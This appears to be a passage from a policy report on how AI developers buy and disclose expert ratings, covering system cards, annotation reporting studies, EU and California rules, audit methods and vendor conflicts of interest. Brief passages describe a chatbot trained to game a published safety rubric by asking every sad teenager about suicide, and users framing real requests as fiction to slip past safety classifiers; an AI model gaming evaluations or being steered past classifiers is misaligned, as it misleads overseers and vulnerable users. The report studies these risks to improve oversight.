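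There appears to be no public lawsuit or FTC complaint over a data vendor's claims about its experts. Competitors can sue over false advertising, but the lawsuit covered in Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) is about alleged theft of trade secrets. Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* is about how Surge treats its workers.

Vendors could reasonably say that their clients don't need much protection. Mercor sends sample tasks on the day a customer asks, and AI developers employ people who can read the samples, compare vendors and measure how the data affects a model. The FTC judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it, and OpenAI's buyers presumably know that not everyone in a network of five million people is working. This defence is strongest for coding and office tasks and weaker for mental health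 data, which is harder to check, so a developer may depend more on the experts' credentials.

The defence also doesn't help a parent who reads that a chatbot passed a clinician-informed safety test, because the parent can't inspect the labels or compare vendors. If a developer uses the phrase "clinician-informed" to promote its chatbot, the FTC could ask what the clinicians actually did. An hour spent commenting on a rubric would be weak support for a claim that clinicians had found the chatbot safe.

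## What is disclosed about expert data and what should be

A parent who wants to know what clinicians contributed to a chatbot's safety would probably start with its system card, the long document a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, runs to more than 200 pages, and its section on "crowd workers" is two sentences long. Anthropic says that it hires people through data work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and that it only uses platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. It doesn't name a platform in that section or say how many people did the work, what qualifications they had or what they earned. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section with the same title.

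A few pages later in the September card, Anthropic gives a much fuller description of another group of experts, who tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It names Frontier Design Group, which ran one of the exercises with five PhD-level biologists. It prints the whole scale on which other experts scored the model's help, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook to 4 for insights that few experts could provide, and plots each expert's score as a separate dot. The card also shows that two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

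Anthropic can publish its experts' scoring scale and their disagreements even on a very dangerous subject, and in this case it has an obvious reason to, because the scores support its decision to release the model. OpenAI likewise gave the number of clinicians and their rate of agreement when it announced its mental health improvements. Developers have less reason to describe the people whose preferences went into training, although those preferences affect how a chatbot treats every user.

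### Earlier model documents

Developers used to publish more. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documents on six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives and how the company hired and prepared its raters. Most of the answers came from the earliest documents.

| Early documents | Suppliers named | Information about raters | Instructions |
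|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Upwork, Scale AI | 40 contractors, with their location, age, gender and education | Published |
| Anthropic (2022) | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | All in the US, with ethnicity, age, gender and education | Screenshots published |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | None | Tests that some had to pass, but no number or demographics | Partly described |
| Google, Gemini (2023–24) | None | Diversity considered for some projects | None |
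| Alibaba, Qwen (2024–25) | None | None | Six criteria, briefly described |

Chalkidis found no further disclosure from OpenAI about how it hired raters for GPT-4 and later models. By Claude 3, Anthropic had switched to its general statement about platforms. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned "human-generated data from our vendors" but gave no details.

Some of the decline in what developers disclose about human raters has fairly innocent explanations. The early documents were mostly research papers, while the later ones concentrate on test results and new abilities. Companies also began to use more data written by models, which Meta said made up most of its training data for Llama 3. But sales of expert data have grown enormously since then, so developers can't have stopped describing human raters just because they were no longer paying for their work.

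The instructions given to labellers may be the most important information missing from disclosures about expert data. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Suppose someone asks how many painkillers are dangerous, and one reply gives a number while the other asks whether the person is safe. The same labeller could correctly prefer the first reply in training and the second in the evaluation. Someone who knew only that 40 contractors had compared the replies could not tell which rule they were following.

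### What researchers report

Academic researchers have fewer commercial secrets to protect, but they also leave out a lot. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how papers on language technology describe the people who label or judge their data. They searched the field's main venues from 2018 to 2025 for phrases such as "human evaluation", then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. They counted tasks separately because a single paper might use doctors for one task and students for another. On 72 tasks that people had also coded by hand, the model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 agreement between two people.

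Each task gets a reporting score:

score = attributes reported / attributes that apply

Ten attributes, including recruitment, training and pay, apply to every task. Another five, including raters' age and political orientation, apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech. The remaining six depend on the set-up, so a paper with one rater doesn't lose points for not reporting agreement between raters. A paper's score is the share of applicable attributes it reports, so a paper that reports 9 out of 18 scores 0.5. Every attribute has equal weight, so a paper that omits its instructions loses no more than one that omits its raters' ages.

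Papers usually reported how they recruited labellers (90 percent of tasks), how expert the labellers were (87 percent) and how many items they labelled (86 percent). The papers reported the details a reader needs to judge the labels much less often.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18% | 32% |
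| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| How disagreements were settled | 23% | 24% |
| Raters' ages | 1% | 7% |

The figure for expertise is inflated by 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. For the other 1,606, papers described the raters' expertise 78 percent of the time. That percentage is uncertain, because two people coding the same task agreed about expertise only about half the time. An omission doesn't prove that the researchers skipped a step, since they may have trained their raters without mentioning it.

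The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, increased slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly. In 2022 the field's main association, the ACL, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it produced a large immediate improvement, perhaps because authors had already begun to report more. This suggests that a voluntary checklist may not be enough.

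Two other trends are relevant to safety data. The share of tasks done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19 to 37 percent between the two periods, while the share done by crowd workers fell from 47 to 25 percent. Researchers who used people to evaluate a model's output consistently reported less than those who used people to build a dataset. A study in which psychiatrists rate a chatbot's replies would fall into the group that reported less.

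### A vendor's workforce described

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a company can disclose about people it found through a vendor. The paper describes a test that researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA built for AI agents that operate computers. Their vendor supplied 25 annotators and reviewers, who spent more than 5,000 hours labelling each step the agents took.

| Country | Share | Number of people, out of 25 |
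|---|---|---|
| India | 56% | 14 |
| Nigeria | 24% | 6 |
| Brazil | 8% | 2 |
| Pakistan | 8% | 2 |
| Ethiopia | 4% | 1 |

Wang and colleagues also list the annotators' degrees. In the technical group, 55 percent had a Bachelor of Engineering, but so did 40 percent of the "non-technical" group, so the label alone would have misled readers. All annotators needed at least six months' experience with this kind of work and passes in tests of English, Linux and the labelling process. A reviewer labelled each task before seeing the annotator's version, and the paper reports the agreement between the two on each question. It also reproduces the guidelines, including the rule that annotators must skip any task whose goal isn't completely clear.

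The description still omits the name of the company that recruited everyone, which is called only "our vendor", and the annotators' pay rates, which they knew in advance according to the ethics section. The test has little to do with safety, and its questions are easier to settle than whether a reply is good for a suicidal teenager. But the description doesn't depend on the subject, so a developer could publish the same kinds of facts about 25 psychologists.

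*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) makes similar disclosures about a public dataset of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and English. It reports that Grok 3 wrote the requests and that three paid native speakers from the relevant country labelled each one. A majority vote among those three and an expert coordinator decided the type of danger. The paper also discloses that annotators had to choose the most apparent danger when a request involved several, so anyone training a classifier on the labels knows that a request marked as fraud may also involve another danger.

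### What the law requires

Four sets of rules in the European Union and California could cover expert judgments that a developer buys.

| Rule | Who sees the information | Does it cover bought judgments? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, in training and testing | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
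| EU public summary of training content | Everyone | Yes in training, no if used only for testing | Same dates |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Authorities | Yes, explicitly | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | Yes, in training, fine-tuning and testing | January 1, 2026 |

The first two come from Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. Developers must explain in their technical documentation where training and testing data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and how many data points there are. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. The Act doesn't mention annotators here, but developers who fill in the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice describe the methods and resources used to annotate data. An official who requested the form could therefore learn something about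 a developer's experts, but the public couldn't.

The European Commission's template for the public summary covers every stage of training, including alignment. Ratings bought from a vendor would fit most naturally under private datasets from third parties. If a dataset isn't publicly known, a general description is enough. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had obtained text and preference data from private suppliers, without mentioning that psychiatrists were involved.

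The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are the most relevant to labelling. Article 10 requires suitable practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Developers must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, and the technical file must describe labelling procedures. But these rules apply to listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients, and to products such as some medical devices. A general chatbot that teenagers confide in would usually fall outside them. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, so the first won't apply until December 2027.

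AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets online. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, the types of labels, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so it covers more expert work than the EU's public summary does. But because it requires "sources or owners", a developer that owns the ratings it commissioned could arguably list only itself.

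None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell the public how many experts it used, what qualifications they had, how much they earned or how often they agreed.

### A one-page record

A developer could disclose most of this on one page. The invented entries below are for a developer that buys clinicians' ratings of 1,200 chatbot replies to teenagers in distress.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
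|---|---|---|
| Use | Trains a safety classifier; not used in any test | Public |
| Supplier | Northgate Data, which recruited and paid the clinicians | Public |
| Experts | 24 in the US: 10 psychologists, 8 social workers, 6 psychiatrists; 19 currently treat teenagers | Public |
| Selection | 310 applied; 24 passed an interview and a test whose answer key the developer wrote | Public |
| Instructions | Two hours' training and a 14-page guide, revised after 400 replies that nobody re-rated | Public, without details of self-harm methods |
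| Pay and time | $110 an hour, for up to 20 minutes per reply; no bonuses | Public |
| Ratings | Three clinicians per reply, working separately | Public |
| Agreement | Unanimous on 780 replies (65%); alpha 0.49 | Public |
| Final labels | 420 unsafe by majority vote; the developer then changed 36 of these to safe | Numbers public, reasons to an auditor |
| Exclusions | 150 more replies dropped as too ambiguous | Number public, replies to an auditor |
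| Individual votes | Listed under code numbers | Auditor |
| Identities | Names, licences and declared financial interests | Auditor |
| Conversations | Full text, with 50 harmless examples published | Auditor |
| Price | Amount paid to the vendor | Withheld |

Without the record, the developer could truthfully say that 24 qualified clinicians had labelled the data, and an outsider would not know that a third of the labels follow an older version of the guide. The record also shows that the developer overruled the clinicians on 36 of the 420 replies that most of them considered unsafe, or about 9 percent. The developer may have had good reasons, but readers would know to ask for them. They would also see that 150 replies were dropped. If the clinicians had split on all of those, they would have been unanimous on only 58 percent of the full set.

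The record includes most of what Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting. It also covers three facts that are particularly important when a developer buys from a vendor: who wrote the answer key, what changed during the project, and who made the final decisions. Vendors and developers already need nearly all of this information to run a project, so writing it down should cost little compared with hiring the clinicians.

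### Objections to publishing

Developers have good reason to keep some of this information secret. A rival could copy a detailed rubric without paying for the expert's work, and the price paid to a vendor is ordinary commercial information. But a rival gains very little from learning that 24 clinicians rated 1,200 replies and agreed on 65 percent of them. Naming the vendor also usually reveals little, since reporters have already identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as Mercor's clients.

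Fear of embarrassment may deter companies from disclosure more than fear of being copied. A developer that publishes 65 percent agreement among its experts looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's experts agreed less. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A legal requirement would solve this by making everyone publish at once. Large customers could have much the same effect by refusing to buy without a record of how much the experts agreed.

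The experts' privacy deserves more caution. Someone who labels child abuse or extremist material could face harassment if they were named, and it is easy to identify people by accident. The 4% of Wang and colleagues' workforce in Ethiopia is one person, whom coworkers could probably recognise. A simple safeguard is to combine any group smaller than five, so that workforce would be reported as 14 people in India, 6 in Nigeria and 5 elsewhere. The groups of psychologists, social workers and psychiatrists in the invented record are all large enough to report separately. A panel of three psychiatrists would be too small, so details of their backgrounds should go to an auditor unless they agree to publication. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against collecting sensitive personal data just to fill in a form. For example, a developer doesn't need to ask psychologists about their politics if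 the psychologists are only checking whether a reply includes a crisis number.

Publishing a rubric can also make it less useful. If a safety test awards points for asking directly about suicide, a developer can train its chatbot to ask every sad teenager the question and do little else. Keeping the rubric secret permanently would prevent this, but clinicians outside the project could then not point out its errors. The VERA-MH rubric was published with an invitation to comment. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria, keep the test conversations private and replace them regularly. The objection to publishing is weaker for a rubric used only in training, since the developer already has it. For safety classifiers, the concern is that users may try to get around them. If a classifier's guide exempts fiction, some people will present a real request as a story, so the developer should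 be able to withhold the exact exceptions.

On dangerous subjects, developers can usually disclose information about their experts without revealing the dangerous details. Anthropic published its experts' scores for biological and chemical weapons scenarios and the scale they used, but not the scenarios. Sometimes the list of topics is itself sensitive, for example if it shows which steps in making a pathogen the developer thinks a model could help with. The developer should then give that list only to an auditor with suitable security clearance, but could still safely publish the number of biologists and their rate of agreement.

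Even when a developer is willing to publish details of how it used experts, confidentiality agreements can keep those experts from correcting the record. Experts on many projects can't name the client or describe the work except in general terms. If a developer claimed that clinicians had 20 minutes for each reply when they had ten, anyone who knew the claim was false would risk breaking a contract by saying so. Developers could fix this by adding a clause to their contracts with vendors that lets experts publicly confirm or dispute anything in the published record, without revealing the conversations or the developer's other plans. The clause would cost almost nothing, and a developer with an accurate record would risk little by adding it.

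## How expert data can be audited

When a developer says that 24 licensed clinicians rated its data, readers cannot verify the claim from the statement alone. An auditor can check it by examining the vendor's files and having other people repeat some of the work. There appears to be no standard procedure for auditing expert data. The six checks below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, because there is little point in paying for new ratings if the original raters were impostors.

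### People and instructions

The auditor starts by checking identities and licences. They draw labels at random and look up who produced each one, so the busiest accounts are the most likely to be checked. They confirm each licence with the board that issued it, then make a short video call to see whether the licence holder is the person doing the work. If a share *p* of the labels came from impostors, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5 percent of labels from impostors, the chance of finding at least one in 60 checks is about 95 percent.

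This check catches bought accounts and expired licences, but it misses a genuine psychiatrist who last treated a teenager 20 years ago or one who copies her ratings from a chatbot.

Next, the auditor collects every dated version of the labeling guide, along with the practice items and their answer keys, and matches each label to the version in force at the time. This shows whether the dataset mixes old and new rules, and where the client's policy replaced the experts' own judgment. The documents don't include anything reviewers told experts but didn't write down, so the auditor should also interview a few experts without the vendor present.

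### Rating a sample again

In the third check, new experts rate a random sample of the items. The auditor should recruit them through hospitals or professional associations, hide the original labels from them and give them as much time as they need. Their ratings can reveal carelessness by the vendor's experts and habits those experts picked up from coaching. FutureHouse did a similar check of Humanity's Last Exam, using published research instead of new raters. Re-rating can't reveal a mistake that the whole profession makes.

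If 200 randomly drawn items include 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 10 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the observed rate is 10 percent in a sample of 200 items, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6 and 14 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

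The formula fails when the auditor finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A better method is to find the highest true error rate at which a clean sample would not be very surprising. If 1 percent of labels had severe errors, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, or 100 severe errors in a dataset of 10,000.

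| Items checked | Errors found | True rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 6–14% |
| 800 | 80 | 8–12% |
| 300 | 0 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | below 0.1% |

These figures hold only if errors are independent, but a careless clinician makes many of them. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per rater and ρ measures how similar one rater's errors are. If ten clinicians each produced 20 of the 200 labels and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The sample gives about as much information as 69 independent items, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to 7. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling a few labels from each of many raters.

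### Rare and severe errors

Random samples are a poor way to find the errors that matter most. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels approve a reply that ignored a teenager's suicidal intent. A random sample of 200 would contain one such label on average, and about 37 percent of such samples would contain none.

The auditor therefore needs a second sample from the conversations where such errors are likely. A search for signs of suicide risk might pick out 500 conversations containing 40 of the 50 bad labels. If the auditor checked 200 of these at random, they would find about 16 bad labels. This 8 percent error rate applies only to the 500 conversations, and reporting it for the whole dataset would overstate the dataset's error rate sixteenfold.

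The search would also miss some dangerous conversations, such as one in which a teenager mentions giving away his guitar. To measure how often raters miss subtle signs like this, clinicians could write 50 such conversations and mix them into the vendor's ordinary work. If the raters missed five, the estimated miss rate would be 10 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 3 and 22 percent.

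### When a different answer isn't an error

All of these calculations require someone to decide what counts as an error. In Jafari's study, psychiatrist C gave a 2 for boundaries to nearly every reply that psychiatrist A gave a 4. An auditor who hired C to check A's scores would conclude that A was almost always wrong, and one who hired A to check C's scores would conclude that C was. Both error rates would be meaningless because they would depend entirely on whom the auditor hired.

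An audit is better when the new experts judge both whether each label follows the guide and whether a competent clinician could defend it. For example, suppose they disagree with the original label on 50 of 200 items. In 20 cases, the rater misread the conversation or broke a clear rule. In 12, the rater followed the guide, but the new experts think the guide is wrong. In the other 18, the guide allows either answer. The raters' error rate is then 10 percent, rather than the 25 percent that counting every disagreement would give. The auditor should report the other 30 cases separately, since retraining the raters wouldn't fix them.

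### The same conversations at two vendors

A fourth check is to send two vendors the same conversations and instructions. Clinicians at the same vendor will sometimes disagree, so the auditor needs a baseline. Each vendor could randomly split its clinicians into two groups and have one clinician from each group rate each of 300 conversations. If clinicians from the same vendor agree on 75 percent of the conversations and clinicians from different vendors agree on only 62 percent, the choice of vendor is affecting the labels. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, as long as each group is large enough that one harsh rater doesn't matter. The vendors shouldn't know which conversations belong to the audit, because they may assign those to their best clinicians.

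Comparing data from two vendors that use the same instructions reveals effects of recruitment and coaching that neither vendor could see in its own data. It doesn't show which vendor is right or reveal errors caused by the shared instructions. Some experts also work for several vendors, which makes the two pools look more alike than separate pools would.

### What quality control removed

The fifth check compares the labels before and after quality control. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside AI safety, in which raters judged whether AI-generated videos obeyed the laws of physics. The researchers recruited 459 people from universities, mostly non-experts, and removed 107 of them (23.3 percent). The most common reason was giving everything the same or nearly the same score. Strong disagreement with other raters counted only alongside another warning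 sign, such as never playing the video.

Lin and colleagues compared the effect of their quality control with that of removing raters at random, which they did 200 times. Dropping a random 20 percent of raters moved the video models' average scores by about 0.025 points on a five-point scale, and dropping 30 percent moved them by 0.033. The actual quality control moved them by 0.059, about twice as much as random removal of a similar size, so the raters it removed had scored differently from the rest.

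The shift was small, and the removal rules in this case make carelessness a good explanation. An auditor who found the same pattern in clinicians' ratings would have to look at who was removed and why. If the vendor had removed everyone who disagreed with an answer key, the shift might mean that it had removed clinicians with a particular outlook. The check is also impossible without the original labels, so the developer's contract should require the vendor to keep them.

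### Testing the model for one outlook

The last check tests whether the reward model or automated judge built from the data favors a single clinical outlook. Clinicians write 100 pairs of acceptable replies. In each pair, one reply gives a crisis number and stops, while the other keeps the user talking. Independent clinicians might split 55 to 45 between the two kinds. If the model or judge prefers the crisis number in 92 pairs, it has learned one side of a professional dispute.

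The auditor should test recruitment, the guide, the aggregation rule and the training separately, because any of them could produce a lopsided result. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models learned people's priorities much better than the finished language models did, and training can make a chatbot almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. The test shows that the model follows one outlook, but it finds only the disputes that the clinicians thought to write pairs about. The earlier checks help to explain why the model follows that outlook.

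### Raters under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit based on the hypothesis that long exposure to distressing material and stressful working conditions changes what raters prefer. It predicts that strained raters will favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that are slow to suggest help. Raters at one vendor often work under the same conditions, so they may all shift in the same direction.

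The paper illustrates how a small shift in ratings could cause a larger shift in a chatbot's replies. If strain affects 20 percent of ratings and makes raters 15 points more likely to choose the validating reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. This adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two replies' reward scores. With a typical training penalty of 0.1, that would in theory more than triple the odds of the validating reply, so a chatbot that would otherwise give each reply half the time would give the validating one 77 percent of the time.

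The proposed audit measures chatbots' replies, not raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each prompt from every model. Software then measures features such as how early the reply validates the user's feelings and how many validating statements it makes for each suggestion of help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strong in replies to distressed users and weak in replies to factual questions. The warmth should be more even across prompts if a company simply trained its chatbot to be friendly.

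Anyone can run this part on a public model, but it can't show that strain caused the pattern. The paper acknowledges that a company might have designed its chatbot that way. The clinicians who trained it might also share the outlook of Jafari's psychiatrist B, who wanted replies that kept people engaged. Identifying the cause would require individual ratings over time and each rater's workload, breaks and earlier exposure to distressing material. Companies generally keep this data private. The paper doesn't test the hypothesis on real or simulated ratings. The percentages above are illustrative, and the planned pilot study has not yet been run.

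A vendor could test the central idea more directly by randomising the order in which clinicians see distressing and neutral conversations, then comparing how they rate similar replies early and late in a shift. If their ratings didn't change, strain within a shift would be an unlikely source of bias, though strain that builds up over months might still matter.

### AI-written work and provenance records

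None of these checks reliably catches an expert who has a chatbot do her work. Detection software makes too many mistakes to prove that she did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 written answers come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest answers. Of the 125 answers it flags, 45, or 36 percent, will be honest. An expert who edits the chatbot's text may avoid detection altogether.

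Vendors could respond with more screenshots and recordings, but these would invade experts' privacy and still miss a chatbot running on a phone. A *provenance record* is less intrusive. It shows who produced a judgment, under which instructions and for what pay, and what anyone changed later. For one rating, it might contain:

- the expert's code number and the date when someone last checked their licence;
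- the version of the guide and the rate of pay;
- when the expert opened the conversation and when they submitted the rating;
- the original rating, any comment and any AI help the expert declared;
- each later change, with the reason and the code number of the person who made it.

The rating platform can collect all of this without monitoring anything else on the expert's computer. Lin and colleagues used similar information, including how long people stayed on a page and whether they had played the video. They treated this information cautiously because the play counter sometimes failed and a careful person can be quick.

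With these records, an auditor could find every label made under an old guide, or every "unsafe" that a reviewer changed to "safe". A vendor could falsify the records later, so it should send a copy to the developer or an outside body each day. The records can't prove that an expert did her own thinking. An auditor could ask a few experts to explain some of their recent ratings in a short call, but even a clinician who did her own thinking may not remember them after rating hundreds of conversations.

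### Who could audit, and at what cost

The developer is best placed to start an audit because it already has the labels and usually the instructions, though it needs the vendor's permission to see identity records and deleted ratings. But a developer that wants to release its chatbot has a reason not to audit the data too thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing certified 96 percent of the plane's parts itself, and in internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

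An independent body would be more credible, but it would need contractual access to the individual votes, the full conversations, every version of the guide and the experts themselves. A regulator could demand this access by law, even from an unwilling vendor, though it might struggle to hire people who understand the material. It could instead leave routine audits to independent bodies and repeat a few of them without warning.

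The main expense is experts' time. If three clinicians each spend 20 minutes on 400 conversations, half of them random and half high-risk, the work takes 400 hours and costs $44,000 at $110 an hour. The two-vendor comparison also takes 400 hours. At a 33 percent margin, the vendors would charge about $164 an hour, or $66,000. The total is $110,000 before the auditor's time, or 22 percent of a typical $500,000 data contract. A developer wouldn't want to pay this for every order, but it seems reasonable for data that determines how a popular chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

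Checking documents is much cheaper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that having people code what research papers disclosed about 72 annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or less than €90 per task. A vendor's internal files would take longer to read than a published paper.

### Whether current proposals reach vendors

Many organisations now want outsiders to audit AI companies. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January (Fortune, 2026). Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. A first-level audit takes weeks and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system and largely trust what the company tells them. A second-level audit takes months and costs $1 million or more, and auditors also see internal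 documents and some of the training data. The two highest levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible, would cost several million dollars a year.

These audits could cover some expert data. The paper's list of useful information includes training data summaries, test datasets and scoring rubrics, as well as inquiries to outside parties, which could include a vendor. But the audited company is always the developer, and the list doesn't include a vendor's recruitment files or its raters' original votes. The paper calls developers "upstream" because other businesses build on their models, yet vendors are further upstream. The paper's own example of food safety includes the kind of supplier testing that these audits lack. Farmers and dairy cooperatives test raw milk, the processing plant tests it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the way.

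In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would examine the companies' models and their "training, deployment, oversight, operational, and safeguard practices." Buying clinicians' ratings is arguably a training practice, so an evaluator could ask about it, but the vendor that sold the ratings wouldn't have to answer.

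Other plans focus on who does the auditing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies currently assess themselves or choose who assesses them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. None of the main proposals appears to give auditors a right to inspect an expert-data vendor.

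Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI and AI that facilitates self-harm among the risks auditors should examine, but they find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover these mental health risks. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws might never look at the clinicians' ratings. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to influence AI governance elsewhere.

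Developers could close much of the gap by writing contracts that require vendors to keep original labels and open their files to the developer's auditor.

### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A developer might argue that audits are unnecessary because it can test the chatbot directly, and that a few bad labels in the training data haven't done any harm if the chatbot responds well to suicidal teenagers. This is a good argument when the developer can find the right answer without relying on expert opinion, as it can when checking whether a crisis number works.

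Most tests of a chatbot's judgment also rely on experts' ratings, and those experts may come from the same vendor that supplied the training data. For example, a vendor's clinicians might have learned to overlook indirect signs of suicidal intent. If a developer trains a chatbot on their ratings, then tests it with an automated judge that was checked against ratings from their colleagues, the chatbot could miss the indirect signs in 10 percent of the test conversations while the judge passes every one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* identifies the same problem in reward models, which developers usually test on ratings held back from the same pool of raters.

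If independent clinicians reviewed 200 of these test conversations, they would probably find about 20 failures. The developer would then know that both its chatbot and its test were faulty, but would still need to audit the data to learn whether the cause was the guide, the time limit or the choice of clinicians.

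## Which conflicts of interest arise and what rules could govern them

A clinician who follows the guide and reads every conversation carefully can still have a financial reason to prefer one answer. A *conflict of interest* is a financial or professional interest that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Auditors can find errors in a dataset, but they usually can't tell whether someone's interests caused them. Medicine and finance therefore have rules about the interests themselves.

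| Who has the interest | What it is | How it could bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Wants more work from the vendor | Gives the answers that reviewers accept |
| Expert | Owns shares in the developer | Rates its chatbot too kindly |
| Expert | Offers therapy or sells a rival app | Rates chatbots too harshly |
| Vendor | Sells training data to companies whose models it ranks | Flatters its customers, or tests mainly what its data teaches |
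| Vendor | Belongs partly to one of its customers | Favours that customer, or lets it see rivals' plans |
| Developer | Pays for a test that its own model must pass | Chooses a lenient test, or hides a bad result |

An expert's pay from a data vendor can be a larger conflict of interest than her shares in an AI developer, even though the shares are more obvious. Suppose a psychologist earns $1,500 a week from a vendor and owns $20,000 of shares in the developer whose chatbot she rates. If a good safety result raised the share price by 1 percent, she would gain $200. If the vendor dropped her eight weeks early, she would lose $12,000. A disclosure form that covered only shares would miss the larger interest.

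The same rater or vendor can also have opposing interests. A therapist who fears losing patients to chatbots may want to rate the chatbots harshly, but may also want to please a vendor whose clients make them. Mercor ranks AI companies' models, and says on its *Frontier data for frontier AI* page that the top five AI labs use its services. It could benefit from high scores, which would please those customers, or from low scores, which would give them a reason to buy more data.

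### Telling an interest from a bias

Researchers can sometimes test whether a conflict of interest has affected people's ratings. Suppose 20 clinicians who own shares in a developer and 20 who don't each rate 100 replies from its chatbot, half of them labelled with the company's name. Both groups call 80 percent of the unlabelled replies safe. Of the labelled replies, the shareholders call 88 percent safe and the others 81 percent. This is good evidence of bias, because the shareholders are more lenient only when they know whose chatbot they are rating. If they had been more lenient than the others by the same amount with and without the label, the reason might have been a different clinical outlook.

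Hiding the chatbot's name from raters is also an easy protection, and both *SAFE-Teen* and VERA-MH used it. But it doesn't remove a therapist's interest in seeing all chatbots fail, and raters may still recognise a familiar chatbot by its style.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent stake, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta. The stake gives Meta no votes (Axios, 2025, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*), but Wang was to remain on Scale's board while working for Meta (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*).

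After Meta's deal with Scale AI, Meta's rivals worried that it would learn about their plans. A developer's orders and instructions show what its models do badly, as the leaked Google manuals did. Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days of the deal, Google was talking to other vendors and planning to leave, according to a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Microsoft and xAI were reportedly also looking to distance themselves from Scale, according to Nolan's *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (2025).

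OpenAI's departure is harder to interpret. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said just after the deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days the company confirmed that it was phasing the work out. A spokesperson told Metz that the phase-out had begun before the deal because OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

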